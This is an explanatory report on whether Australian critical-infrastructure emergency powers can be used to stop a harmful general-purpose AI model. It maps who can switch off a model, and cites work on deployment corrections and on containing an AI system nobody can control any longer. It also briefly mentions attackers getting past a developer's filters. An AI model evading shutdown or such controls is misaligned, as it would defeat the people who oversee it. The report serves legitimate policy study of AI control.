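# Government emergency powers over AI models: whether critical-infrastructure directions can stop a model that is causing widespread harm

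## Emergency directions and the parties that run an AI model

Critical-infrastructure law protects services that a country cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, banking, telecommunications and hospital care. Most of its rules are routine, such as requiring the operator of a grid or a bank to plan for hazards and report cyberattacks. In a crisis, many governments can also issue an emergency direction, which is a legally binding order that tells a named operator what it must do, or stop doing, while the crisis lasts.

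Governments designed these powers for things like power stations and telephone exchanges, and it is much less clear whether they work on artificial intelligence. Suppose a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and which companies have built into many products, is running in a data centre and causing harm across the country. Criminals are using it to break into banks, and some of the products that depend on it have begun to give dangerous answers. A minister wants it stopped tonight. Who should get the order, and would that party have to obey?

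A government could plausibly need to act quickly. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on AI policy, has warned the Australian government that a compromised model embedded in several critical sectors could cause cascading harm within hours.

### The four parts of an emergency direction

The first part is the trigger, the facts that must exist before a government may use the power. On a grid, a fire or a failing transformer is usually enough. AI is a harder case because, as Good Ancestors' *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure* (2025) points out, a large AI facility can be the victim of an attack or the source of one. If the trigger is damage to the facility, the government can't use the power when the facility is working normally but its output is causing harm.

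The addressee is the party the government may lawfully order. A utility normally holds a licence or appears on a register, so the minister's staff can identify and contact it. The permitted action is what the order may require the addressee to do. A law that allows the government to order one action, such as handing over information, restoring a service or switching something off, may not allow it to order the others.

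Safeguards limit an emergency order by setting who must agree to it, how long it lasts, who can review it and who pays for the damage. They matter because stopping a model can also hurt people. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, a plan for how AI companies should respond to dangerous models already in use, warn that shutting a model down can break the applications that depend on it, and that in some industries this could cause deaths. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers cutting networks and even electricity to contain an AI system that nobody can control any longer. He expects the containment itself to do extreme harm, since life-support equipment also needs power.

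Each law and order below is assessed on what triggers it, whom it can direct, what action it permits and what safeguards apply. A power that fails on any one of these may be useless in an emergency.

In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous machines from escalators to AI, Perez (2026) first asks what kind of stop is physically possible, and only then who may order it, on what evidence and on whose knowledge. However well the law is drafted, a valid direction can go to someone who has no means of stopping the model. This can easily happen with AI, and understanding why requires knowing who runs a model.

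### How a model reaches a hospital

A developer trains a model by using computers to repeatedly adjust an enormous set of numbers until the model's predictions improve. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. Running it to answer a request or carry out a task is called inference. Inference for a single request takes far less computing than training, but a popular model answers a great many requests, so companies run large models on thousands of specialised processors in data centres.

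A hospital might buy a diagnostic tool from a software firm. The tool has no model of its own. When a doctor opens a scan, the tool sends it to a cloud company, which runs a copy of the developer's model and returns a reading. The doctor sees the result in a few seconds and may not know which model produced it.

At least five organisations are involved in producing that reading. The hospital uses the tool. The software firm is the downstream business that built the model into a service, and it is also the cloud company's customer. The cloud company is the host because the model runs on its machines, and it is also a reseller if it sells access to the model as a ready-made product. The developer trained the model and usually decides who may use it. The landlord owns the building and supplies power and cooling, but may not handle the servers at all.

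In practice, one firm often holds several roles at once, as OpenAI does by doing the research, providing the models and running a chatbot on them, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The legal names also vary. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, the developer in this example would be a model provider, the software firm a system provider and the hospital a deployer. The middle of the chain doesn't vary much. Nearly all AI deployments depend on the big cloud companies for computing, storage and networks, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

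### What each party can see and switch off

Each of these parties can shut something off, but what they can shut off varies a good deal. The party that can see the harm most clearly rarely has the most useful means of stopping it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Bad results in its own wards | Its own use of the tool | The tool in every other hospital |
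| Software firm | Requests and answers that pass through its tool | The tool, a feature of it, or its link to the model | The model, for all other customers |
| Reseller | Which accounts call which model | An account, or its own offer of the model | The same model from other sellers |
| Developer | Use of the model through its own service | An account, a feature or the whole model | Copies of the weights outside its control |
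| Host | Bills, hardware use, the rough type of work | An account or a server | The model on other hosts' machines |
| Landlord | Its tenants and their power use | The electricity to the building | The model in other buildings |

The developer has the most precise controls over a model if it has kept the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues group these controls by what they restrict, and expect a company to combine them to suit the threat. A developer can block particular users, limit the number of requests, remove a feature or filter the answers, forbid certain uses, and finally withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it.

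The milder measures would suit a minister who wants to stop the harm without disrupting hospitals. *Deployment Corrections* describes an invented case in which a company finds people using its model for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. The company restores a cap on requests per hour but exempts safety-critical customers it had listed in advance, such as emergency services. A hospital on that list would keep its diagnostic tool. In a second invented case, attackers have learned to get past the company's filters. The company considers the same kind of exemption but rejects it because the attackers could break into the exempt accounts. The hospital would then have to fall back on a weaker system or its own staff. Some attacks therefore rule out the exemption that a minister would most like to include in a direction.

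Developers have withdrawn models before. O'Brien and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours, and Galactica, which Meta withdrew after three days. But they note that neither product had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it, so these precedents are not very reassuring.

A host, meaning a company that rents out computing power, can easily cut off a customer's account, and hosts do so routinely. Cutting off one particular model requires knowing which model the customer is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that a host could not learn this without looking at the customer's code or data. It can probably tell whether a large customer is training a model or running one, using billing records and measurements of how hard its hardware is working. Heim and colleagues thought that further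 technical work might let hosts identify particular models, and their assessment is more than two years old.

Heim and colleagues leave aside services in which the cloud company itself offers a ready-made model. In those services, the company knows which model it is serving. Whether the cloud company in the hospital example can stop the model therefore depends on which product the software firm bought. If the firm bought access to the model, the cloud company can withdraw that access. If the firm rented only the machines and loaded the weights itself, the cloud company sees an account doing a lot of inference and can either close it or leave it open.

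A data-centre operator may know even less. Good Ancestors describes a hypothetical foreign customer who rents processors in Sydney and uses them to run automated attacks on Australian banks. Intelligence officers trace the attacks to the data centre, but the operator struggles to work out which customer is responsible, or even exactly who its customers are. Good Ancestors argues for wider regulation, but its scenario fits Heim and colleagues' findings about the limits on what a host can see.

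The remaining option is to cut the power to the data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI systems are confined to data centres. That is right as engineering, but a large model may run in many buildings, which also have other tenants. Cutting the power would also disrupt services that rely on the model. In another of Good Ancestors' scenarios, attackers disable the cooling and power of a Tasmanian data centre, and diagnostic tools and bank fraud checks fail when the model goes down. A lawful order to cut the power would affect patients in much the same way. Perez adds that a sudden loss of power may corrupt the logs that investigators need afterwards.

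AI agents complicate every row of the table. An agent is a model joined to an ordinary computer program that can act on the model's output, for example by sending an email or placing an order. The model only produces the request, and the program carries it out. Different firms often run the two on different servers. If the developer stops the model, the program may still complete the instructions it already has. If someone shuts down the program's server, the model stays available to its other users, and the program's owner can restart the program elsewhere. Perez counts six places to interrupt such a system (the model, its connections to outside tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the processors and the power supply) and finds that interrupting any one of them doesn't stop the whole system. These interruptions also don't reverse payments that have already gone through.

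### Why a law about physical assets can miss

The same party usually owns a power station, runs it, notices its faults and can shut it down. A government can therefore designate the station as critical infrastructure, send its operator a direction and expect a response. With an AI model, these roles are split among four or five parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor has a complete picture of how the system works, and that placing every duty on one of them would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

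Knowledge was divided in older industries too. Airlines don't build their own aircraft, but they have engineers and flight data and can argue with the manufacturer. Perez makes this comparison and finds nothing similar in AI. Banks and hospitals often encounter the harm before the developer does, yet they can't inspect the model. What they learn gives them grounds to stop using it themselves, but no say over its use elsewhere.

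A direction to a hospital that uses the model would stand on firm legal ground, because governments commonly treat hospitals as critical infrastructure, but it would leave the model running for everyone else. The data centre that runs the model may be a better addressee, since it is large, fixed and easy to find, but the law may not cover it. A law may count a data centre as critical only because of whose records it keeps, which made sense when companies rented space there to store files. A data centre that runs a general-purpose model may hold little besides the model's weights. Good Ancestors argue that the SOCI Act, Australia's main critical-infrastructure statute, has this gap. Even where the law does cover the data centre, its owner may have no more precise option than turning off the power.

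Laws written specifically for AI tend to leave out the infrastructure that AI systems run on. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found that none of those in force covers the servers on which a system runs, the processors or the power supply. Infrastructure law does cover this equipment, but it is hard to extend from there to the model.

Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 per cent of them nobody stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop was conceivable but missing, and in 506 of those legal authority was missing. These figures should be read with caution. The database collects things that went wrong, so by design it contains few successful stops, and Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the legal share. Where the harm was physical, or the system was an agent, the technical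 means to stop it was usually missing. A new emergency power would do little in those cases unless someone had already built a way to stop the system.

The developer may also be abroad, and it can keep control of a model even when the model runs on local machines. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a guide for British businesses, warns that a technology company can shut down a service remotely even when the data centre is in Britain. The guide also quotes contract terms that let Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, suspend a customer where the law prohibits the service, without liability for the customer's losses. If an emergency direction counts as such a prohibition, the software firm behind the hospital's tool could recover nothing from Anthropic under those terms, and any compensation would have to come from the safeguards in the emergency law. In June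 2026, an American government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 worldwide. *A stop sign*, a commentary from the Australian research centre ADM+S, observed that control over access had been entirely within United States jurisdiction, wherever the user was.

An Australian minister in the opening example might therefore have power over a building whose owner can't identify the model, but not over the foreign company that could withdraw it in minutes. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its weights, even that company may be unable to stop it. The company can shut down its own service but can't retrieve the copies, and O'Brien and colleagues describe their whole set of controls as largely unenforceable for such models. The minister would have to find each host running a copy, and some copies may be on machines in other countries.

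## Australia's emergency powers under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act

Australia's main emergency powers over infrastructure companies are in Part 3A of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, or SOCI Act. They let the federal government demand information from a company, order it to act, and finally send government cyber specialists to work on the company's computers. Parliament created the powers in December 2021 and widened them three years later. The current text, in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018), is a compilation dated 4 June 2026.

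A hypothetical attack on an electricity distributor shows how the powers work together. The distributor runs the poles and wires for 600,000 customers in one state. Intruders get in through the remote login of a contractor that maintains the control-room software and start opening circuit breakers. Several suburbs lose power, a hospital switches to its generators, and the intruders still have access.

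### Which companies and assets the Act reaches

The distributor's network is a critical infrastructure asset because it serves at least 100,000 customers, the threshold for an electricity network. The SOCI Act has 22 categories of these assets, including ports, banks, hospitals with intensive care units and, under section 12F, certain data storage and processing facilities. The Minister can add others through published rules, or privately if publicity would create a risk.

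Each asset has a responsible entity, which in this case is the company that holds the licence to run the network. Part 3A also covers a wider group called relevant entities. This group includes anyone who operates the asset, anyone who owns at least 10 per cent of it or can influence it through a smaller stake, and any managed service provider, a firm that manages some aspect of the asset for someone else. The contractor is a managed service provider, so the government can direct both the contractor and the distributor.

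The contractor doesn't have to be Australian, because the Act also applies outside Australia. However, an asset located abroad can't be a critical infrastructure asset. An order would be much harder to enforce than to issue if the contractor had no staff or property in Australia.

The Act also defines a larger class, the "critical infrastructure sector asset", which covers any asset that relates to one of eleven sectors of the economy, such as energy, health care, or data storage or processing. "Asset" includes computers, programs, data, premises and "any other thing". A neighbouring network with 40,000 customers would be too small to be a critical infrastructure asset, but it would be a critical infrastructure sector asset because it relates to the energy sector. Its owner does not have the Act's main routine duties. The government can still direct that owner in an emergency if the same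 incident is affecting, or is likely to affect, at least one critical infrastructure asset.

### The trigger

The distributor must report a cyberattack within 12 hours of learning that the attack is significantly disrupting supply, and can do so by telephone. The Secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, the department's most senior official, may then apply to the Minister for a ministerial authorisation. The Secretary cannot delegate the application, and the Minister cannot delegate the decision. If a written application would take too long, the Secretary can apply orally, including by phone, and complete the paperwork within 48 hours.

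Under section 35AB, the Minister must be satisfied of four things:

1. An incident has occurred, is occurring or is imminent.
2. It has had, is having or is likely to have a "relevant impact" on at least one critical infrastructure asset.
3. There is a material risk that it has seriously prejudiced, is seriously prejudicing or is likely to seriously prejudice the social or economic stability of Australia or its people, the country's defence, or national security.
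4. No existing federal, state or territory regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

The first two are fairly easy to meet. The Act does not define "incident". A relevant impact is any direct or indirect effect on an asset's availability, integrity or reliability, or on the confidentiality of its information. The incident can therefore begin elsewhere, as it did here with the contractor, as long as it affects the network.

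The third condition is much harder to meet, because it concerns the nation and not just the asset. An hour-long blackout in a few suburbs would be unlikely to qualify. Hostile control of the breakers that supply 600,000 customers probably would, and the Minister doesn't have to wait for the wider blackout, since a material risk of likely harm is enough. If the incident relates to a national emergency that the government has already declared under a separate 2020 law, the declaration replaces this condition, but the other three still apply.

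The fourth condition could be hard to meet in practice because electricity already has its own regulators, some with emergency powers. Suppose state officials can order the distributor to ration power but can't make the contractor close its remote connection. The Minister could then reasonably conclude that existing law falls short. If a state official could order the disconnection, the Minister would find that conclusion harder to justify, because the condition concerns what another regulatory system could do. On a strict reading, a state regulator that has an adequate power but is slow to use it might prevent the Minister from using the federal power, unless the Minister decides that a slow response isn't effective.

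### Demanding information

The information-gathering direction in section 35AK is the mildest of the three powers. The Minister approves information gathering about the incident in general, and the Secretary then decides whom to ask and what to ask them. The Secretary must have reason to believe that the recipient has information that may help in deciding whether to use a power under the Act. The request must also be proportionate and technically feasible.

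In the example, the Secretary orders the contractor to hand over records of every account that connected to the control room that night. The contractor must comply as far as it can. It can't refuse on the ground that the records might incriminate it, though courts generally can't admit them as evidence against it. The Secretary can't use the power to get around the laws that protect private communications. A company that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of up to 150 penalty units. A penalty unit is a standard sum that the government raises from time to time, and it was A$330 from November 2024.

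### Ordering a company to act

The records show that the intruders are using the contractor's login system. The contractor refuses to switch it off because its other customers depend on it. The government can now use an action direction under section 35AQ, which requires a relevant entity to do, or not do, a specified thing.

The Minister has four more conditions to meet before authorising one:

- The company must be unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps to respond to the incident.
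- The direction must be reasonably necessary for the response.
- It must be proportionate, given its effect on the company's activities, on the asset and on anyone else who will feel the consequences.
- Compliance must be technically feasible.

To keep the order proportionate, the Minister might require the contractor to cut only its connection to the distributor, since shutting down the whole login system would lock the contractor's staff out of other companies' networks. The Minister also has to settle the terms because, unlike an information-gathering direction, an action direction must be identical to the one in the ministerial authorisation, and the Secretary can't change it.

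The distributor has been helping from the start, and if it is already taking every reasonable step, the condition about unwillingness prevents it from receiving an action direction. It might well want one, because a company that obeys a direction in good faith is protected from damages claims.

The Act has no fixed list of what an action direction may require. Its examples of responding to an incident are preventing an imminent one, reducing its impact and restoring an affected asset. An order to switch something off could serve any of these purposes. But the Minister can't use a direction to make a company attack the people behind the incident, or to let government specialists in when the separate rules for intervention ought to apply. A direction can require one company to give personal information to another, for example so that banks can watch the accounts of customers whose details the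 intruders stole, but only if the minister responsible for privacy law agrees.

### Sending in the Australian Signals Directorate

Suppose the contractor obeys, but the intruders have left a hidden program in the control room and neither company can remove it. Under the last of the three powers, in section 35AX, the Secretary can make an "intervention request", which asks the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national agency for signals intelligence and cyber security, to do the work itself. The request is made to ASD, and the companies have no right to refuse the intervention.

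The conditions are stricter. The Minister must be satisfied that an action direction wouldn't be a practical and effective response, and that the relevant entities, taken together, are unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps. The requirements of necessity, proportionality and feasibility apply again. The Prime Minister and the Defence Minister must both agree, and can do so orally.

Once authorised, ASD may take only the kinds of action listed in section 35AC. These include accessing and altering computers, installing software to analyse them, copying or deleting data and programs, disconnecting machines from a network and taking them away. In the control room, ASD staff would probably isolate the infected computers, delete the hidden program and restore clean data. If the distributor refused to let them in, they could enter anyway, and police could help by using reasonable force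 against property. The Act doesn't authorise anyone to use force against a person. ASD also can't use this power to attack the intruders, and it must return whatever it removes.

### What changed in 2024

All three powers originally depended on a cyber security incident, which the Act defines as unauthorised access or changes to data or programs, or unauthorised interference with computers or communications. In the December 2021 version on the Federal Register of Legislation, Part 3A was headed "Responding to serious cyber security incidents". The heading no longer includes "cyber", following changes to Part 3A by the *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention) Act* (2024) that took effect on 20 December 2024.

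The government can now issue information-gathering directions and action directions for any incident that meets the trigger, but it can still make intervention requests only for cyber security incidents. If a bushfire, or a faulty software update that the contractor was entitled to install, had blacked out the distributor's suburbs, the government could demand information and give orders. It couldn't ask ASD to intervene under Part 3A, because nobody would have done anything unauthorised to a computer.

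### Time limits, penalties and review

Before authorising an action direction, the Minister must normally show the company a draft and allow it 24 hours to comment. The Minister can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose, as it would while intruders are opening circuit breakers. The authorisation and the direction can also be given orally. In theory, the government could issue a binding order well under an hour after the Secretary's phone call.

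A ministerial authorisation lasts for up to 20 days, and any direction made under it ends when it does. The Minister can give a new authorisation immediately afterwards, any number of times, but must take account of how many have already been given. The Minister must revoke an authorisation that is no longer necessary.

Breaching an action direction is a crime, unless the company took all reasonable steps to comply. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine of 120 penalty units, or both. The fine is about A$40,000 at the 2024 rate, and courts can generally fine a company up to five times as much. A large business could pay that without much difficulty, so a criminal conviction is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

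A contractor isn't liable in damages for what it does in good faith to comply with an order, and neither are its staff, its sister companies or its own service providers. The federal government must pay compensation if the Act operates to take property without fair terms. A bakery that loses a week's trade because an order cut its power would probably get nothing from either the contractor or the government.

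Court review of decisions under Part 3A is narrow. The *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021*, which created Part 3A, also added these decisions to Schedule 1 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act. People can't challenge decisions on that schedule through the ordinary statutory route, which is simpler than the alternatives and carries a right to written reasons. A company can still ask the Federal Court or the High Court to decide whether the Minister acted within the law, but it will usually have had to comply by then.

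Other checks apply after the decision. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, receives a copy of every authorisation within 48 hours. The Secretary must give the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security a written report on any incident in which the government used these powers, describing each direction or request. Within three months after an intervention, the head of ASD must report to ministers on what the agency did and how well it worked.

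### The separate power in section 32

Section 32 contains an older directions power, which the Minister can use before anything has gone wrong. Like an action direction, it lets the government order a company to do or stop doing something, but it differs in almost every other respect.

| | Action direction (section 35AQ) | Section 32 direction |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident affecting a critical infrastructure asset | A risk of an act or omission "prejudicial to security" in connection with such an asset |
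| Possible addressees | Responsible entities, major owners, operators and managed service providers | Responsible entities, major owners and operators |
| Assets covered | Critical infrastructure assets and sector assets | Critical infrastructure assets only |
| Time to comment | 24 hours, or none | 28 days, or less if urgent |
| Maximum length | 20 days, renewable | None fixed in the Act |
| Penalty for breach | Criminal: prison, a fine or both | Civil: up to 250 penalty units |

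"Security" here is defined by the law governing the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service. It covers threats such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference, but not floods or honest mistakes. The Minister must also have tried to negotiate in good faith, consulted the state government, and concluded that no existing regulatory system could deal with the risk.

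The hardest requirement to meet is an adverse security assessment from ASIO, a formal document that must contain advice on a security issue and a recommendation for specific action. The assessment must be about the company that will receive the direction. Suppose ASIO had learned, months before the attack, that a foreign government was pressuring the contractor. If the contractor only maintained software and didn't operate any part of the network, the Minister couldn't direct it under section 32. The Minister could order the distributor to stop using the contractor, but only with an adverse assessment of the distributor, which may have done nothing wrong.

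In *Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers in Part 3* (2026), the Department of Home Affairs acknowledges that the section 32 power can be difficult to use against time-sensitive threats, and that the condition about other regulatory systems gives companies acting in bad faith a point to litigate. It has proposed relaxing the requirements behind both problems.

### Systems of National Significance

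The Minister can also declare a critical infrastructure asset to be a System of National Significance under section 52B. The Minister must consider what would happen to the country if a hazard seriously affected the asset, and how far other critical assets depend on it. An electricity distributor that supplies hospitals, water pumps and telephone exchanges would be an obvious candidate. The declaration is private, and disclosing it without authority is generally an offence. The owner can object before the declaration is made, normally within 28 days, and can ask for a review once a year.

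Part 3A, which contains the emergency direction power, applies to the distributor in the same way with or without designation. Designation lets the Secretary require the distributor to keep a response plan for cyberattacks, run exercises and test its systems for weaknesses. Each duty applies only if the Secretary imposes it by written notice. If the distributor can't or won't do the testing, government officers can do it.

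The Secretary can also require regular reports to ASD on how the distributor's computers are operating. If the distributor lacks the technical means to produce them, the Secretary can make it install software that sends the information to ASD automatically. On the night of the attack, ASD might then notice the strange logins before the distributor did, and the Minister would have better evidence when deciding whether to act. But these duties all concern cyber security, and the 2024 changes didn't extend them to other kinds of incident.

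### Objections, and the record of use

Technology companies were prominent critics of the 2021 bill. Microsoft argued that officials who lacked detailed knowledge of a company's systems could make an attack worse by stepping in. Amazon Web Services questioned whether the triggers were specific enough, and asked what companies could be ordered to do and whether they could appeal. The government replied that the powers were a last resort for emergencies a company couldn't or wouldn't handle, and pointed to the conditions the Minister would have to meet. The parliamentary committee examining the bill recommended passing the emergency powers quickly and leaving most of the routine duties for a second law, which followed in 2022.

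The reply addresses misuse better than incompetence. A minister who wanted to harass a company would have to satisfy a long list of conditions, and would also need the Prime Minister's agreement before sending in ASD. But Microsoft worried that well-meaning officials would make mistakes under pressure. The main protection against such mistakes is the company's chance to explain why an order won't work, and the Minister can skip that step in the fastest-moving emergencies, when mistakes are most likely. The requirement that compliance be technically feasible helps a little, but it depends on what the Minister believes at the time.

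No minister is publicly known to have used Part 3A, but a use may not have been made public. Even the existence of an authorisation can be protected information, and disclosing protected information without permission is an offence. However, the Secretary must report each year, for presentation to Parliament, how many authorisations the Minister gave for each of the three powers, so any use should eventually appear in those figures, even if the company is never named. The report must also cover any directions under section 32. When Home Affairs described problems with the section 32 power in 2026, it used a hypothetical data-storage company as its example rather than a past direction.

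The meaning of the trigger is also unsettled, because no court is known to have ruled on what counts as an "incident" under Part 3A, or on how indirect an impact on a critical infrastructure asset can be and still qualify. This hardly matters for an attack on an electricity network, which would qualify under almost any reading.

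## Do these powers reach a general-purpose model in an Australian data centre?

In December 2025, the charity Good Ancestors told an independent review of the SOCI Act that if a model running in an Australian data centre were causing widespread harm, for example by carrying out large-scale espionage, the government could not issue an action direction under section 35AQ. It reasoned that section 12F, which defines the data centres that count as critical infrastructure assets, leaves out centres that serve the general public, and that the government can't direct the centres left out.

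Good Ancestors is largely right about section 12F, but it is probably wrong to conclude that a data centre outside that section can never receive an action direction. The Act also allows directions about the wider class of critical infrastructure sector assets once an incident has affected a critical infrastructure asset, such as a bank. The power does not apply at all when a model harms people without affecting any infrastructure, a situation that neither of the charity's scenarios covers.

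### Why section 12F leaves out most AI data centres

Under section 12F, a data centre must pass a test about its customers and a test about its data. The customer test requires the company that owns or operates the centre to use it "wholly or primarily" to serve governments or companies responsible for other critical infrastructure assets. A centre that stores records for three big banks would pass this test, but one that runs a general-purpose model for millions of students, office workers and small businesses would fail, even if every big bank in Australia also used it.

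The Act doesn't define "primarily", so it is unclear whether to count customers, revenue or computing time. It also deals with government customers and infrastructure customers in separate subsections, so on a literal reading, a centre that does 30 per cent of its work for governments and 30 per cent for banks could fail both tests.

Intermediaries make the customer test harder to pass. When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from a software firm, the cloud company's customer is the software firm. Even if the hospital counts as the end user, section 12F also requires the cloud company to know how its centre is being used. The Act requires a hospital to inform any company that handles business critical data for it. The hospital would inform the software firm, which may have no duty to tell the cloud company.

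The data test requires the service to relate to "business critical data". This means personal information about at least 20,000 people, or certain information about a critical infrastructure asset, such as its risk plans or the information its owner needs to operate it. Good Ancestors, a charity, points out that an AI data centre may hold only model weights, which don't much resemble patient records or a power station's control settings. It therefore doubts that the test works as Parliament intended, even when a hospital depends on the model.

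This argument is good for a centre that only trains models, but weaker for one that runs them. When hospitals send scans to a model, the centre processes personal information, and a few busy hospitals would soon pass 20,000 patients. The test concerns the data the service relates to, so it shouldn't matter that the weights contain no patient records. A hospital that couldn't operate without the model might also argue that the weights are information it needs to operate, since the Act defines data to include "information in any form". No known court decision settles the point. For a centre that runs general-purpose models, the customer test is the bigger obstacle.

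Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (2025), from a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, contains a similar analysis. It notes that a centre's main customer during training is the AI developer, and that its users after training are too varied for critical infrastructure to make up most of them. It concludes more cautiously that such centres "may" fall outside the Act.

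Good Ancestors' main example is a campus in Sydney that OpenAI and NEXTDC, an Australian data-centre company, announced in December 2025. According to the charity, the 550-megawatt campus would cost A$7 billion, and NEXTDC's chief executive, Craig Scroggie, called it "nation-building digital infrastructure" for government, finance, defence, research and business. Good Ancestors still expects it to fall outside section 12F, because OpenAI would train general-purpose models there and governments and banks would be only some of the many customers who later used them.

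Scroggie's list of customers complicates this a little, because the Act's definition of an asset covers a single computer as well as a whole facility. If NEXTDC set aside one hall for government records, section 12F could apply to that hall but not to the one next door, where OpenAI served the public. If a bank runs a model on its own machines and feeds it customer records, section 9 will usually treat those machines as part of the bank's own critical infrastructure asset. The gap is in shared machines that serve everybody, which is where general-purpose models mostly run.

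Good Ancestors' *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, which describes its evidence to a parliamentary inquiry that began in October 2024, recommended explicitly adding AI systems and models to the definition, but the definition in force in June 2026 still doesn't mention them. The Department of Home Affairs has since acknowledged in a consultation paper that some of the Act's asset definitions no longer fit the way companies deliver and control modern services.

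### Directing a centre that is not critical infrastructure

A data centre outside section 12F isn't subject to the Act's routine duties, so its operator doesn't have to write a risk management program, report cyberattacks or register its owners. The centre can still be subject to action directions, because sections 35AB and 35AQ also allow directions about sector assets when the incident affects, or is likely to affect, a critical infrastructure asset. Good Ancestors assumes that these directions can't reach such a centre, but the text on the Federal Register of Legislation doesn't support this.

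The order can therefore go to a different company from the one that was harmed. If a model in a Sydney data centre attacks a bank in Melbourne, the damage to the bank triggers the power, and the order can go to the data centre even if the data centre is working perfectly. Stopping the attack at its source would count as responding to the incident, because it would reduce the effect on the bank.

The powers reach the model only if the data centre is a sector asset. Section 8D lists data storage or processing as a sector, which section 5 defines as the part of the economy that provides data storage or processing services. These services include any "data processing service" that uses computers and that a company provides on a commercial basis. Inference very likely counts as data processing, because a customer sends text or an image, computers perform calculations on it, and the customer pays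 for the result.

A free chatbot might not be a commercial service, although a company that offers one to attract paying customers is probably acting commercially. A developer that trains a model on its own machines isn't yet providing a service to anyone, but a host that rents machines to a developer is. The Minister can make rules that exclude particular services from the definition.

A company resisting an order would probably dispute what "relates to" means in the definition of a sector asset. Section 8E lists assets that automatically relate to each sector, and for data storage or processing it lists only those that meet section 12F. The company could argue that no other assets qualify. But then sector assets would hardly differ from critical infrastructure assets, and Parliament plainly thought they did. Section 35AD, for instance, has separate consultation rules for a sector asset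 "other than a critical infrastructure asset".

The Department of Home Affairs' *Exposure Draft Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Bill 2020 Explanatory Document* (2020) supports the same reading. It described help for companies responsible for sector assets when serious cyberattacks affected critical infrastructure assets. The document explained a draft and was not written with general-purpose AI models in mind, but the Act kept the same structure.

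The Act's definition of an "operator" covers only critical infrastructure assets. The government could therefore direct a company about a sector asset only by treating it as a managed service provider, or as an owner with at least a 10 per cent interest or enough influence. This shouldn't cause much trouble, since a company that runs a data centre manages it in any ordinary sense of the word.

The text therefore supports an action direction to an AI data centre after an attack on a bank, a hospital or another critical asset. No court is known to have considered the question. Global Shield Australia describes the emergency powers as untested and warns that legal disputes could waste time in a fast-moving crisis. A minister who used the sector-asset route would be relying on a good reading of the Act, but one that nobody had tried, and the company's lawyers could cite Good Ancestors' submission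 against it.

### Designating the centre as critical infrastructure

The Minister can avoid this uncertainty by publishing rules under section 9 that make a data centre a critical infrastructure asset before anything goes wrong. The rules may cover a whole class of assets, such as Australian data centres that run models above a certain size. This is close to what Good Ancestors and Global Shield Australia have asked for, and Parliament wouldn't need to amend section 12F. The Minister must first consult the state's premier and the responsible state ministers, and give them 28 days to comment, or less if the matter is urgent.

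Section 51 allows the Minister to privately declare a particular asset to be critical infrastructure. The company named as responsible for the asset normally has 28 days to comment, but the Minister can set a shorter period in urgent circumstances, and the Act sets no minimum. The Minister can make a private declaration only if public knowledge of the asset's status would create a risk to the country. That would be hard to show for a campus that its own chief executive has promoted as nation-building infrastructure.

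Both routes require the asset to relate to a listed sector and the Minister to be satisfied that it is "critical to" Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security. The Sydney campus might meet this condition once banks and hospitals couldn't easily do without it. Global Shield Australia accepts that frontier AI models might not be critical infrastructure yet, but expects them to become as essential as electricity in the medium term. A minister who agreed with that timetable might struggle to designate them now. The wording also fits dangerous data centres badly, because it would be strange to call a centre critical to economic stability when criminals are using it to attack banks.

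Designation is more useful as preparation than as an emergency measure. If a bank is already under attack, the sector-asset route is available without designation. Designation in advance could bring the centre under the routine duties, make it eligible to become a System of National Significance and make the separate directions power in section 32 available. Damage to the centre would also count towards the trigger, so the Minister wouldn't have to find a hospital or bank that the damage had affected.

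### The building, the developer or the customer

Even if the government can direct a data centre's owner, that owner may not be the best company to direct. Suppose NEXTDC owns the Sydney campus and supplies its power and cooling, while OpenAI controls the model. NEXTDC is legally easier to direct because it owns a building that houses computers for commercial data processing. But it may be able to do little more than cut off electricity or network connections, whereas OpenAI could close one account or stop offering the model in Australia without affecting the other tenants.

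The legal basis for directing the developer is less certain. Since programs and data count as assets, the copy of the model in Sydney could itself be a sector asset. OpenAI would then be a relevant entity because it owns the model. Alternatively, if OpenAI manages how the servers run its model, it could be a managed service provider for those servers. Both arguments fit the words of the Act, but they depend on a court accepting that Part 3A covers a set of weights or the operation of a model.

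A foreign developer would not be exempt, although the order could be difficult to enforce. A model that runs entirely on overseas machines raises further problems. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would usually fail the condition that compliance be technically feasible, because the developer doesn't control other people's copies.

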